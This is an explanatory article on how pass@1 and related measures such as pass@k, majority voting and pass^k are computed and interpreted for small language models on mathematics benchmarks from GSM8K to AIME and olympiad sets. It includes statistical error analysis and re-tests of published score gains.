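# Pass@1 accuracy and small language models on math benchmarks, from grade school to olympiad level

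## What pass@1 measures and how it is computed

Pass@1, read "pass at one", is the share of problems in a benchmark that a language model answers correctly when it has one attempt at each. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers. The common mathematics benchmarks range from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, through MATH, a set of school competition problems graded by difficulty, to the American contest papers AMC and AIME and collections of olympiad problems. Developers of small language models usually give pass@1 on these sets as their main result, and one model's scores can differ so much between sets that they look contradictory. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports that one model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84.9% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, and 28.7% on the thirty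 problems of the 2024 AIME.

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Papers define "small" differently. A limit of about ten billion parameters includes the models of 1.5 and 7 billion that Hochlehnert and colleagues ran on a single graphics processor. Frontier models are the strongest available at a given date and are usually far larger. For example, DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters.

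DeepSeek-R1 is also a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its working at length before its final answer. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek first trained it on a starter set of worked, conversational solutions, then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens responses that earn a high reward. The company then sampled many responses, kept the good ones as further training examples, and finished with more reinforcement learning aimed at helpfulness. Small models can get much of this behaviour with less computation through distillation, which means training them on a stronger model's solutions. DeepSeek made the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the two scores above this way, by training a small mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's solutions.

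### From a problem to a mark

An evaluator first wraps the problem in a prompt. For AIME problems, *Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) added an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer inside a box, a typesetting command that a program can find easily. The model then writes its response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called the temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and as the temperature falls towards 0, the software picks the most likely token almost every time. The random seed, the number that starts the random draws, determines which of the possible responses the model produces.

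The response ends when the model stops or reaches the token limit, the maximum length the evaluator allows. A response that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong. Otherwise, an answer checker, which may be a program or another model, extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. The checker has to accept 1/2 where the reference has 0.5, so Hochlehnert and colleagues advise testing whether two expressions are equal in value instead of matching their characters. The response scores 1 if its answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Benchmarks that work this way are called final-answer benchmarks, and they give no credit for the steps that led to the answer.

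A model's pass@1 score can depend on the evaluation software. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran s1.1, a 7-billion-parameter model, on AIME 2024 through two popular evaluation packages, with the same hardware, sampling settings and seeds. It scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other. The packages differ in how they phrase the prompt, run the model and extract the answer.

Since the response is a random draw, a model does not simply "know" or "not know" a problem. It has some probability of getting it right, which may be 0.9 for one problem and 0.02 for the next. Call this probability pᵢ for problem number i. Pass@1 on a benchmark of N problems is the average:

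pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Nobody can observe the pᵢ directly. One run, which samples one answer to each problem in the benchmark, gives a rough estimate of their average, and several runs with different seeds give a better one. Each pᵢ depends on the prompt, temperature and token limit as well as the model, so two laboratories can correctly measure different pass@1 scores for the same model. With these settings held constant, the pᵢ look fairly stable. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers sampled 50 responses per problem from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on six benchmarks and randomly split each set into halves of 25. Ranking the problems by success rate gave similar orders in both halves, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 or more on every benchmark.

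### The term and its estimator

The pass@k notation comes from research on generating computer programs. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that turned line-by-line descriptions into C++ code. They measured its "success rate at B", the share of tasks for which it found a working program within B trials. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credited *SPoC* with the measure and called it pass@k, where "pass" means passing a program's tests. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over the problems. Their model Codex, a relative of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on public code, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each.

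The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw exactly k answers per problem and see whether any is right. Chen and colleagues pointed out that the result is noisy, and they proposed drawing a larger number n, counting the c correct answers among them, and computing for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The denominator counts every group of k answers that one could pick from the n. The numerator counts the groups that contain only wrong answers. Their ratio is therefore the share of groups in which all k attempts fail, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success. If c is so large that fewer than k wrong answers exist, the numerator is 0 and the estimate is 1.

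For k = 1 there are n groups of one answer each, and n − c of them are wrong, so the formula becomes 1 − (n−c)/n = c/n, the fraction of sampled answers that are right. If a model gives ten answers to a problem and three are correct, its pass@1 is 3/10, or 0.30. For pass@5, C(7, 5) = 21 of the C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

The counting formula gives the right pass@k on average because any particular group of k independent answers fails entirely with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and an average over many such groups has the same expected value. A shortcut is to put the estimated pass@1 directly into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so that an estimate of 0.30 gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut gives too low a figure on average, and that the gap remains even when n is more than five times k.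 The gap arises because the estimate of p is uncertain, and an underestimate raises the calculated failure probability more than an equally large overestimate lowers it.

A benchmark's pass@k cannot be calculated from its pass@1 alone, even if the pass@1 estimate is perfect, because pass@k also depends on how the success probabilities vary across problems. Chen and colleagues printed three sample problems on which Codex had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, an average of 0.36. With 100 attempts, success is almost certain on the first two, but its probability is only about 0.39 on the third. The same thing happens in mathematics. In *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 34.2% per attempt on AIME 2025 and 51.1% on pass@4. If every problem had been equally hard for the model, its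 pass@4 would have been about 81%. It evidently had no realistic chance on a large part of the exam, and more attempts helped only on the problems it could sometimes solve.

Mathematics papers adopted both the name and the estimator. Yari and Koto (2026), in *AMIR-GRPO*, drew eight answers per problem and reported pass@1, pass@2 and pass@4. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 45.0%, 55.4% and 63.7% respectively on problems from the 2023 AMC. Labels still vary, and some are ambiguous. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *HIPPOSPARK*, report "Avg@1" and "Best@5" over five answers per AIME problem. "Best@5" could mean either pass@5 or the best of five runs, which are different quantities.

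### Measures that look like pass@1

Greedy decoding also produces one answer per problem. The software always takes the most likely next token, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0. In principle, the model then always gets a given problem right or always gets it wrong, and the score is the share of problems it gets right. This score can be higher or lower than pass@1. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of true-or-false questions that the model answers in one token. If its chance of being right is spread evenly between one third and 1 across the questions, its pass@1 is two thirds. With greedy decoding, it always answers correctly when that chance is above one half and never when it is below, so its score rises to three quarters. Published tables mix the two methods. The evaluation settings compiled by Hochlehnert and colleagues include pass@1 results from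 developers who sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and averaged 64 answers per problem, and from others who used a temperature of 0 and a single answer.

Majority voting asks the model for many answers and submits the most common one. If three of ten answers are correct, the vote succeeds when the seven wrong answers are all different and fails when four of them agree. Voting therefore helps most when a model's mistakes are varied. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter distilled model had a pass@1 of 72.4% on AIME 2024, and a vote among 64 answers raised accuracy to 80.6%. A table that lists the second number beside another model's pass@1 compares a result from 64 attempts with a result from one.

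Best-of-n also starts from n answers, but a scoring rule or a second model picks the one to submit. Pass@k is the limiting case in which the picker always finds a correct answer if one exists among the k. Real pickers do much worse. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex with further training, which solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. When they submitted whichever of 100 samples had the highest average token probability under the model, it solved 44.5%. When they used the tests to choose, it solved 77.5%. A programmer may well have tests to run, but someone with a new mathematics problem has no reference answer to check against, so a high pass@k is of little use to them without a good way of choosing.

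All of these measures except greedy decoding reward a model for extra attempts. Pass^k is instead the probability that all k answers are correct, estimated as C(c, k)/C(n, k). A model with a 0.9 chance of solving a problem gets it right four times in a row only about 66% of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to 18 commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as counting objects in a picture or following a simple rule, and only some are mathematical. They come in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models, all released by November 2026, scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when a group counted only if all sixteen answers, four to each variant, were right.

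Most of that fall comes from small failure rates compounding across variants. The five models answered a single question correctly four times out of four on 94% to 98% of questions. Scores dropped when they had to do this on all four variants, because a model that failed one variant usually passed the other three. The lightest model in the comparison, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, went from 68.7% on one try to 18.6% under this requirement. The design exaggerates how often such models fail at easy tasks in general, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had gotten wrong. Even so, the gap between the two ways of scoring is real, and it can exist when pass@1 is near 100%.

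### The luck of the run and the choice of problems

A measured pass@1 can miss for two unrelated reasons. The model may have been lucky or unlucky in the answers it happened to produce, and the benchmark may happen to contain problems that suit it or do not. Miller's treatment of the second imagines that the N problems are a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. What the evaluator wants to know is the model's average on the pool. If s is that average and K is the number of answers per problem, the variance of the measured score, which is the square of its standard error, is

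variance = [ Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / K ] / N

Var(pᵢ) measures how much the problems differ in difficulty for this model. The other term measures the randomness of the model's answers, which is greatest for a problem it solves half the time and zero for one it always or never solves. With a single run (K = 1), the terms add up to s(1 − s), so the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/N).

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, s is 0.287 and N is 30. The standard error of one run is √(0.287 × 0.713 / 30), or about 8.3 percentage points, so a 95% interval would be roughly 12% to 45%. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a standard deviation of 4.8 points between the model's runs. Variances add, so the part of the standard error due to the choice of problems is √(8.3² − 4.8²), or about 6.7 points.

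Averaging more runs reduces the 4.8-point standard error from variation between runs, but not the 6.7-point standard error from the choice of problems. The combined standard error is still 6.9 points after ten runs and 6.7 after 64, the number DeepSeek used for its distilled models. Averaging many runs is still worthwhile, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten on benchmarks of this size. But the "±" after a published score often describes only the spread between runs, so it understates the uncertainty about how the model would do on a different set of thirty problems.

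The 6.7 points matter when a score is meant to show how well a model would do on new problems, but not when only these exact problems count. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares the second case to a driving test whose questions the authorities have published, where only the randomness of the answers is left. People usually want a model that can solve new problems, so the larger figure is usually the relevant one. It assumes that the problems are a random draw, though, and contest papers are not quite that. Contest writers aim for a similar mix of topics and difficulty each year, which would make the papers more alike than random draws, so 6.7 may be somewhat too high. Contamination, the presence of benchmark problems or close copies in a model's training data, violates this assumption more seriously. A model that has trained on the problems can do much better on them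 than on the rest of the pool, and the standard error does not reflect this.

Scores on MATH-500 are much less noisy than scores on AIME. With 500 problems and a score of 85%, the standard error of one run is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 500), about 1.6 points. Most of the improvement over AIME comes from the number of problems, since the error is proportional to 1/√N. The rest comes from the score, because s(1 − s) shrinks as s approaches 0% or 100%. But a precise score near either extreme may not show which model is better, because almost every model solves almost all the problems on a very easy benchmark and almost none on a very hard one.

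Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the randomness of the answers. In his example, the success probabilities of true-or-false questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Sampling once per question gives a variance per question of 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences in difficulty and 1/6 from the randomness of the answers. Repeated sampling can therefore remove up to two thirds of the total. At a temperature of 0, the variance is still 1/4, but all of it comes from differences between questions, so further sampling removes none of it.

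When two models take the same problems, the difference between their scores can be estimated more precisely than either score alone. A hard set lowers both scores, so much of the error due to the choice of problems cancels in the difference. Wang found that for pairs of models on MATH-500, the remaining error was typically less than half the error from randomness in the answers, which averaging over repeated answers can reduce. For a test of 164 problems on which models score about 50%, Wang calculated that a difference must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant when comparing overall scores from single runs. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Few published tables allow problem-by-problem comparison, because it requires each model's result on every problem, not just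 the total.

### What the number leaves out

The pass@1 checker looks only at the final answer, so a faulty argument that reaches the right number earns full marks. Olympiad graders, who read whole proofs, have found this to be common. Correct working can also end in a wrong answer. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 wrong answers in which a model had slipped while carrying out a simple text procedure, most of them from the lightest models in their comparison. In 42 of these, the response worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

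Pass@1 also doesn't measure how many tokens a model uses to answer. Two of Google's models in the same test, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, had similar pass@1 scores of 94.1% and 92.5%, but Argon used about 1,800 reasoning tokens per question on average and Hydrogen about 13,800. Small reasoning models are cheap per token but can write very long responses, and a user who pays for time or electricity may care more about the total cost than about a point or two of accuracy. Voting raises the total further, since every added answer uses more tokens. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) computed majority voting and best-of-n on AIME problems from the same sampled answers, so both methods used the same number of tokens.

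Pass@1 also doesn't show what a model could do with more attempts, which matters when interpreting an improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model with DeepScaleR, a version of it that other researchers had trained further by reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR was 9.0 points better on pass@1, 0.6 points better on pass@5 and 0.2 points better on pass@10. The extra training seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve in several tries, while adding hardly any new ones. For s1.1, which its developers had trained on solutions written by a stronger model, the gain over its starting point grew with more attempts, from 5.7 points on pass@1 to 13.5 on pass@10. Judged by pass@1 alone, DeepScaleR improved more than s1.1.

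## The same small models on six benchmarks

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested small reasoning models because their developers had scored them under very different conditions, including token limits that ranged from 3,000 to 32,768. The team tested models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, using the LightEval evaluation package on one type of rented machine. They averaged ten runs on each AIME and AMC exam and three on the larger problem sets.

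The 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, known as R1-Distill 1.5B, was the starting point for many of the others. Its profile looks like this:

| Benchmark | Kind of problem | Runs | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | school competition problems of graded difficulty | 3 | 84.9% |
| AMC 2023 | American school contest | 10 | 71.5% |
| OlympiadBench | olympiad problems with a checkable answer | 3 | 52.4% |
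| Minerva | university science and mathematics | 3 | 30.5% |
| AIME 2024 | harder American contest | 10 | 28.7% |
| AIME 2025 | the same contest a year later | 10 | 22.3% |

The small models score much higher on the olympiad set than on AIME, although olympiads are harder contests for people. Most olympiad questions ask for a proof, but a final-answer benchmark can include only questions whose answer is a value that a program can check.

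Google researchers collected Minerva's 272 problems from MIT's free course materials in 2022 to test a model of the same name. Unlike the other five, this benchmark covers subjects such as physics and chemistry, so a low score may reflect missing knowledge of science more than weak mathematics.

The 6.4-point difference between the two AIME exams is about three times its standard error from random variation between runs. Either the 2025 exam was harder for this model or the model had an advantage on the older one, whose problems were online before the model was trained.

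In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Sun and colleagues also tested the larger models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 64 answers per AIME problem. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 31.2% on AIME 2024 and 23.7% on AIME 2025, slightly above the figures in the table. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.4% and 40.0%, gains of 23 and 16 points. Gains that large are impossible on MATH-500, where the smaller model is already within 15 points of a perfect score. Accuracy rose less with further increases in size. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 69.2% and 52.0%, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 71.8% and 56.6%.

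### Why the scores fall so steeply

Suppose a solution takes n steps, a model gets each step right with probability q, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of a correct answer is qⁿ. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time would then solve 90% of 5-step problems, 55% of 30-step problems, and 13% of 100-step problems. Under these simple assumptions, and with the same 98% rate, a score of 84.9% corresponds to a solution of about 8 steps and a score of 28.7% to one of about 62.

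The formula also explains why the same modest improvement can look small on one benchmark and large on another. Raising the accuracy per step from 98% to 99% increases accuracy on a 5-step problem from 90% to 95%, on a 30-step problem from 55% to 74%, and on a 100-step problem from 13% to 37%.

Halving the error rate in this way roughly replaces a score with its square root, because 0.98 is almost exactly 0.99². If the 7-billion-parameter model made half as many errors as the 1.5-billion one, it should score about 56% on AIME 2024 and 49% on AIME 2025. It scored 54.4% and 40.0%, so the first prediction is close and the second is about 9 points too high.

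Taking the square root of a model's average accuracy should overestimate its accuracy after halving its slips when problems differ a lot in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each of half the problems on an exam and no chance on the rest, for an average of 30%. Halving its slips raises its accuracy on the first half to about 77% and leaves the second half at zero, so the average becomes 39%, not the 55% given by the square root of 30%. Some problems need an idea that a small model almost never finds, and careful arithmetic doesn't help with those.

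Reasoning models also depart from the formula because they check their work. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a paper on scoring the individual steps of a solution, explains that a chain of reasoning without backtracking is correct only if every step is correct, while backtracking allows a later step to repair an earlier mistake. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) likewise describes backtracking as a way for a model to revisit its decisions and recover from errors.

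If a model slips on 2% of steps but finds and repairs nine in ten of those slips, its effective error rate falls to 0.2%, and its chance of solving a 100-step problem rises from 13% to 82%. The 82% is idealized because real checks also use tokens, miss errors and sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

However, more checking does not mean more correct answers. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models' correct solutions to mathematics problems contained fewer words that signal a change of mind than their wrong solutions did. In almost all cases, this was also true among solutions of similar length. The most likely reason is that a model backtracks most when it doesn't know how to proceed, though backtracking can still rescue an attempt.

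### Long responses and the token limit

Hochlehnert and colleagues pooled the answers to all six benchmarks and sorted them by length. Short responses were much more likely to be right, and the error rate rose with length, most clearly beyond 10,000 tokens. Responses close to the 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong. The same pattern appeared among complete responses of 10,000 to 15,000 tokens, so truncation was not the main cause. The pattern held for models trained on worked solutions and was stronger for models trained by reinforcement learning.

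Pooling the benchmarks probably explains part of the link between short responses and right answers. A MATH-500 problem tends to get a short response and a right answer, while an AIME problem tends to get a long response and a wrong one. The link therefore does not show that a model would do better on a given problem by writing less. A long response is still a useful warning sign when the right answer is unknown, and the team suggests using length to discard doubtful responses before a majority vote.

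The team varied the token limit from 4,096 to 131,072 for three reasoning models and found that low limits reduced accuracy, especially on problems that need long solutions. A limit that hardly affects a model trained to answer briefly can greatly reduce a reasoning model's accuracy, because the response may end while the model is still checking a correct result. The team recommends allowing at least 32,000 tokens.

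In *Think Twice*, a report on two small models that one researcher built from scratch, Vollmer (2026) started every model in the comparison with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When a response hit the limit, Vollmer reran the problem with a higher limit or none, until every response was complete. These scores measure what a model can do with unlimited time, so someone who runs it on a phone with a fixed token limit will see lower scores.

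### How far the settings move a score

Most settings other than the token limit also affect scores on a small benchmark. The table gives the largest changes that the two teams found.

| Setting | What the researchers varied | Largest change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 20 seeds, nine models | 15 points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC 2023 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Temperature | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | 15 points | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
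| Top-p | steps of 0.1, up to 1 | 8 points | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Hardware | five computing clusters | 8 points on AIME 2024 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Evaluation software | two packages, two models | 4.5 points on AIME 2024 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Text of the problems | versions with and without code for the diagrams | 3.9 points on AIME | Sun and colleagues |
| Place of the instruction | before or after the problem | under 2 points on AIME | Sun and colleagues |

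The 15 points for the random seed are the gap between a model's best and worst runs. Twenty runs with a standard deviation of 4 or 5 points would produce a gap of about that size. Averaging over runs reduces this variation, and the October 2025 version of the Hochlehnert paper recommends at least thirty runs on a set as small as AIME, though its own comparisons used ten to save computation. Sun and colleagues repeated their tests with the same settings and 64 answers per problem, and the AIME scores moved by at most 1.4 points. When they fixed the seed instead, a small model matched or beat a larger one on some seeds.

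Temperature and top-p both control how random the model's word choices are. Top-p limits each choice to the most likely tokens, added in order until their probabilities reach a chosen total. Higher temperatures gave the best scores but also more variation between runs. Higher top-p generally improved scores without adding variation. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise tuning both settings for each model, then keeping them fixed across benchmarks.

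That advice can inflate scores on a thirty-problem exam. If a developer tries eleven temperatures with one run each and reports the best score, chance alone adds 7 or 8 points on average, even if temperature has no effect. With ten runs at each temperature, the inflation falls to between 2 and 3 points. It disappears if the developer picks the temperature on one set of problems and reports the score on another.

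The effect of hardware is harder to remove. Graphics processors add up long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the chip and the software, and rounding makes the totals differ in their last digits. This can change which token the software draws, and therefore the rest of the response. Hochlehnert and colleagues tried to eliminate the problem in three stages. They first ran identical software on the same type of processor in two places. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model from which DeepSeek made R1-Distill 1.5B, scored 7.3% on AIME 2024 in one place and 11.3% in the other. With ten runs in each place, the standard error of that gap is about 1.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

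They then restricted the processors to repeatable operations and compared two types of chip. A 7-billion-parameter model, OpenThinker2, scored 53.0% on one and 57.1% on the other, a gap less than twice its standard error. When they updated all the software and repeated the test on the same machines, another 7-billion-parameter model's score still ranged from 19.3% to 23.0%. They estimate that 2 to 5 points of variation remain under strict controls. Most published improvements of that size on AIME could therefore be due to the equipment.

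The effect of evaluation software is uncertain. The 4.5-point change was in s1.1's score, while R1-Distill 1.5B scored 26.6% in both packages. Each figure averages only three runs, which leaves a standard error of almost 4 points if s1.1's runs vary as much as those of R1-Distill 1.5B. The team describes typical differences between packages as 1 to 2 points.

Prompt format affects scores most for models trained to use a particular conversation layout. These models did best with that layout plus an instruction suited to mathematics, and worst when given only the problem. On MATH-500, however, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored higher with a prompt of meaningless filler text than with the mathematics prompt.

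All these effects look larger on AIME than on MATH-500, mainly because AIME has fewer problems. One answer is worth 3.3 points on AIME, 2.5 on AMC 2023 and 0.2 on MATH-500, where random gains and losses largely cancel. Effects that push every answer in the same direction do not cancel, so a token limit that is too low reduces the MATH-500 score as well.

### Published gains on re-testing

In early 2025 many groups took R1-Distill 1.5B, trained it further by reinforcement learning, and reported large gains on AIME 2024. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.7% for the starting model and found lower scores than the developers had for all four of these descendants:

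| Model | Developers' score on AIME 2024 | Score on re-testing | Gain over R1-Distill 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 8.3 points |
| FastCuRL | 43.1% | 36.3% | 7.6 points |
| II-Thought | 34.2% | 32.0% | 3.3 points |
| OpenRS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 1.0 point |

The team averaged each model's results on each problem over all runs and compared these averages with those of the model it started from. They counted a gain only if a result at least that strong would occur by luck less than 1% of the time. DeepScaleR and FastCuRL met this threshold on many of the benchmarks. Nemotron-RR, a later model, improved on R1-Distill more consistently than any of the early attempts.

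The OpenRS models did not improve on R1-Distill, although their developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench. Neither did STILL-3 or Light-R1, whose developers had started from the 7-billion-parameter version. Two models called L1 did not improve on it either, but their developers had trained them to write shorter responses, so a steady score was a reasonable result.

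A thirty-problem exam will usually miss a true gain of 3 points, which is one extra problem, so failing to detect a gain does not prove that the training did nothing. But the published claims were for gains of 10 points or more, and the re-tests rule out gains that large for OpenRS3.

Some models improved on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025, including II-Thought and several that researchers had trained by reinforcement learning directly from Qwen2.5-Math, without distillation. The reinforcement-learning models made significant gains on AIME 2024 and clear gains on MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret the difference between the two AIME years as overfitting. Developers who check one benchmark while adjusting their training tend to keep any change that raises its score, even if the change doesn't help on new problems.

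That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. II-Thought gained about one problem on AIME 2024, so the lack of a gain on AIME 2025 means little. The models trained directly from Qwen2.5-Math started from very low scores, and on a harder exam a real improvement can be too small to detect. The evidence is stronger for the group as a whole, because the same drop appeared in model after model.

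OpenThinker, OpenR1 and s1.1, which were trained on worked solutions from a stronger model, beat the models they started from on all six benchmarks, including AIME 2025. The team concludes that training on such solutions generalizes better than reinforcement learning. The comparison somewhat favors this method, because it was applied to models that did not yet reason at length, while most of the reinforcement learning began with R1-Distill, which already did. When reinforcement learning started from an ordinary model, its gains were usually about as large as those from conventional training on mathematics examples.

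### Small models at the end of 2026

These models all date from 2025, and small models have since improved a great deal. In October 2026 Vollmer tested open models with identical prompts and answer checkers, averaging accuracy over eight answers per problem on AIME and using one answer per problem on the other benchmarks shown here. IMO-AnswerBench contains problems with checkable answers at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

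| Model | Billions of parameters | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.8 | 43.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 2 | 72.8% | 18.8% | 14.2% | 11.5% |
| SmolLM3 | 3 | 85.2% | 34.6% | 40.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 | 83.6% | 64.2% | 73.3% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 | 88.2% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 | 88.4% | 71.3% | 78.8% | 38.5% |

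Scores still fall steeply from MATH-500 to the harder sets, but for the best models the steep drop now comes after AIME. These models score much lower on this olympiad set than on AIME, whereas R1-Distill 1.5B scored higher on OlympiadBench than on AIME. MATH-500 now barely separates the stronger models. SmolLM3 and Qwen3.5 9B are 3 points apart on it but 37 points apart on AIME 2025, and Qwen3.5 4B scores below SmolLM3 on MATH-500 but almost twice as high on AIME 2025.

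Better training accounts for much of the progress. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reports 74.4% on AIME 2025 for a model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. DeepSeek's R1-Distill 1.5B, built from the same base model, had scored 22.3%. By June 2026 the same line of work had produced a 3-billion-parameter model that scored 94.3% on AIME 2026, according to *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The developers measured the 74.4% and 94.3% scores with their own settings, so these are not exactly comparable with Vollmer's table, but no hardware or sampling effect found in the 2025 re-tests comes close to the 52-point gap between the two 1.5B models.

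## GSM8K and grade-school word problems

GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K) is easier than any of the six benchmarks in the tables above, and the best small models now score about 94% on it. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) because the language models of the time kept failing at multi-step arithmetic. It has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and the answer is one number, almost always a positive whole number. Its makers say a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem.

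People wrote the GSM8K problems, sometimes starting from GPT-3's suggestions. Other workers then solved each problem again, and the team fixed or discarded those on which the answers disagreed. When the team repeated this check on a smaller set, answers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems, which it took as the share with serious errors or ambiguities.

### From a word problem to a mark

One of the problems describes a kennel with three German shepherds and two bulldogs. A shepherd eats 5 kilograms of food a day and a bulldog eats 3. How much food do the dogs need in a week? The solution has four steps:

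1. The shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 kilograms a day.
2. The bulldogs eat 2 × 3 = 6 kilograms a day.
3. Together they eat 15 + 6 = 21 kilograms a day.
4. In a week they eat 21 × 7 = 147 kilograms.

The reference answer is 147. Evaluators usually put five or eight solved examples before the problem, so that the model copies their layout and a program can find its answer. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026), the program takes the number after the words "The final answer is", or the last number in the response if those words are missing. A response that ended "147 kilograms a week, or 21 a day" would therefore be read as 21 and marked wrong.

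A model's GSM8K score can depend more on answer format than on mathematical ability. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested many models with two prompts that differed in their solved examples and in how they phrased the answer. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from DeepSeek scored 18.7% on GSM8K with one prompt and 76.0% with the other. The scoring program rejects a correct answer if its format doesn't match the examples, which probably explains most of that gap.

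The 2021 models failed the kennel problem for a different reason. A 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, fine-tuned on GSM8K, answered 49. The 175-billion-parameter version answered 56 because it calculated a week's food for only one dog of each breed. Both multiplied correctly with the help of a calculator but used the wrong number of dogs.

### Scores from 2021 to 2026

The 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out its working and 5.2% when it gave the answer without working. When Cobbe and colleagues used a second model to choose among 100 solutions per problem, a form of best-of-n, the small model scored slightly higher than the 175-billion-parameter version answering once. From the trend across model sizes, they estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80% without this selection step.

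Small models passed 80% on GSM8K within three years. The later scores below come from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) and *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, May 2026).

| Model | Released | Billions of parameters | GSM8K | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, trained further on GSM8K | 2021 | 6 | 20.6% | Cobbe and colleagues |
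| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2023 | 7 | 39.7% | Mirzadeh and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2024 | 8 | 76.0% | Mirzadeh and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 2024 | 9 | 85.3% | Mirzadeh and colleagues |
| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 8 | 94.3% | Sassella and colleagues |

Gemma 2 9B has about a millionth of the parameters in the 2021 forecast. The forecast assumed that developers would keep training models the same way and only make them bigger.

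GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of 2024, scored 95.2% on GSM8K in tests by Mirzadeh and colleagues. Qwen3 8B scored within a point of that, and each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Qwen3 8B misses about 75 of the 1,319 problems, so a successor can gain at most 6 points. By early 2025, some developers of frontier models had stopped reporting GSM8K.

Many small models still have room to improve on GSM8K. Sassella and colleagues measured 77.9% for Llama 3.2 3B and 81.6% for Gemma 3 4B. Small reasoning models can also score lower on GSM8K than on competition problems. In *PACE*, a paper on shortening models' reasoning, Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that R1-Distill 1.5B averaged 75.5% on GSM8K and 84.0% on MATH-500 over 16 runs. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 91.5% and 92.8%.

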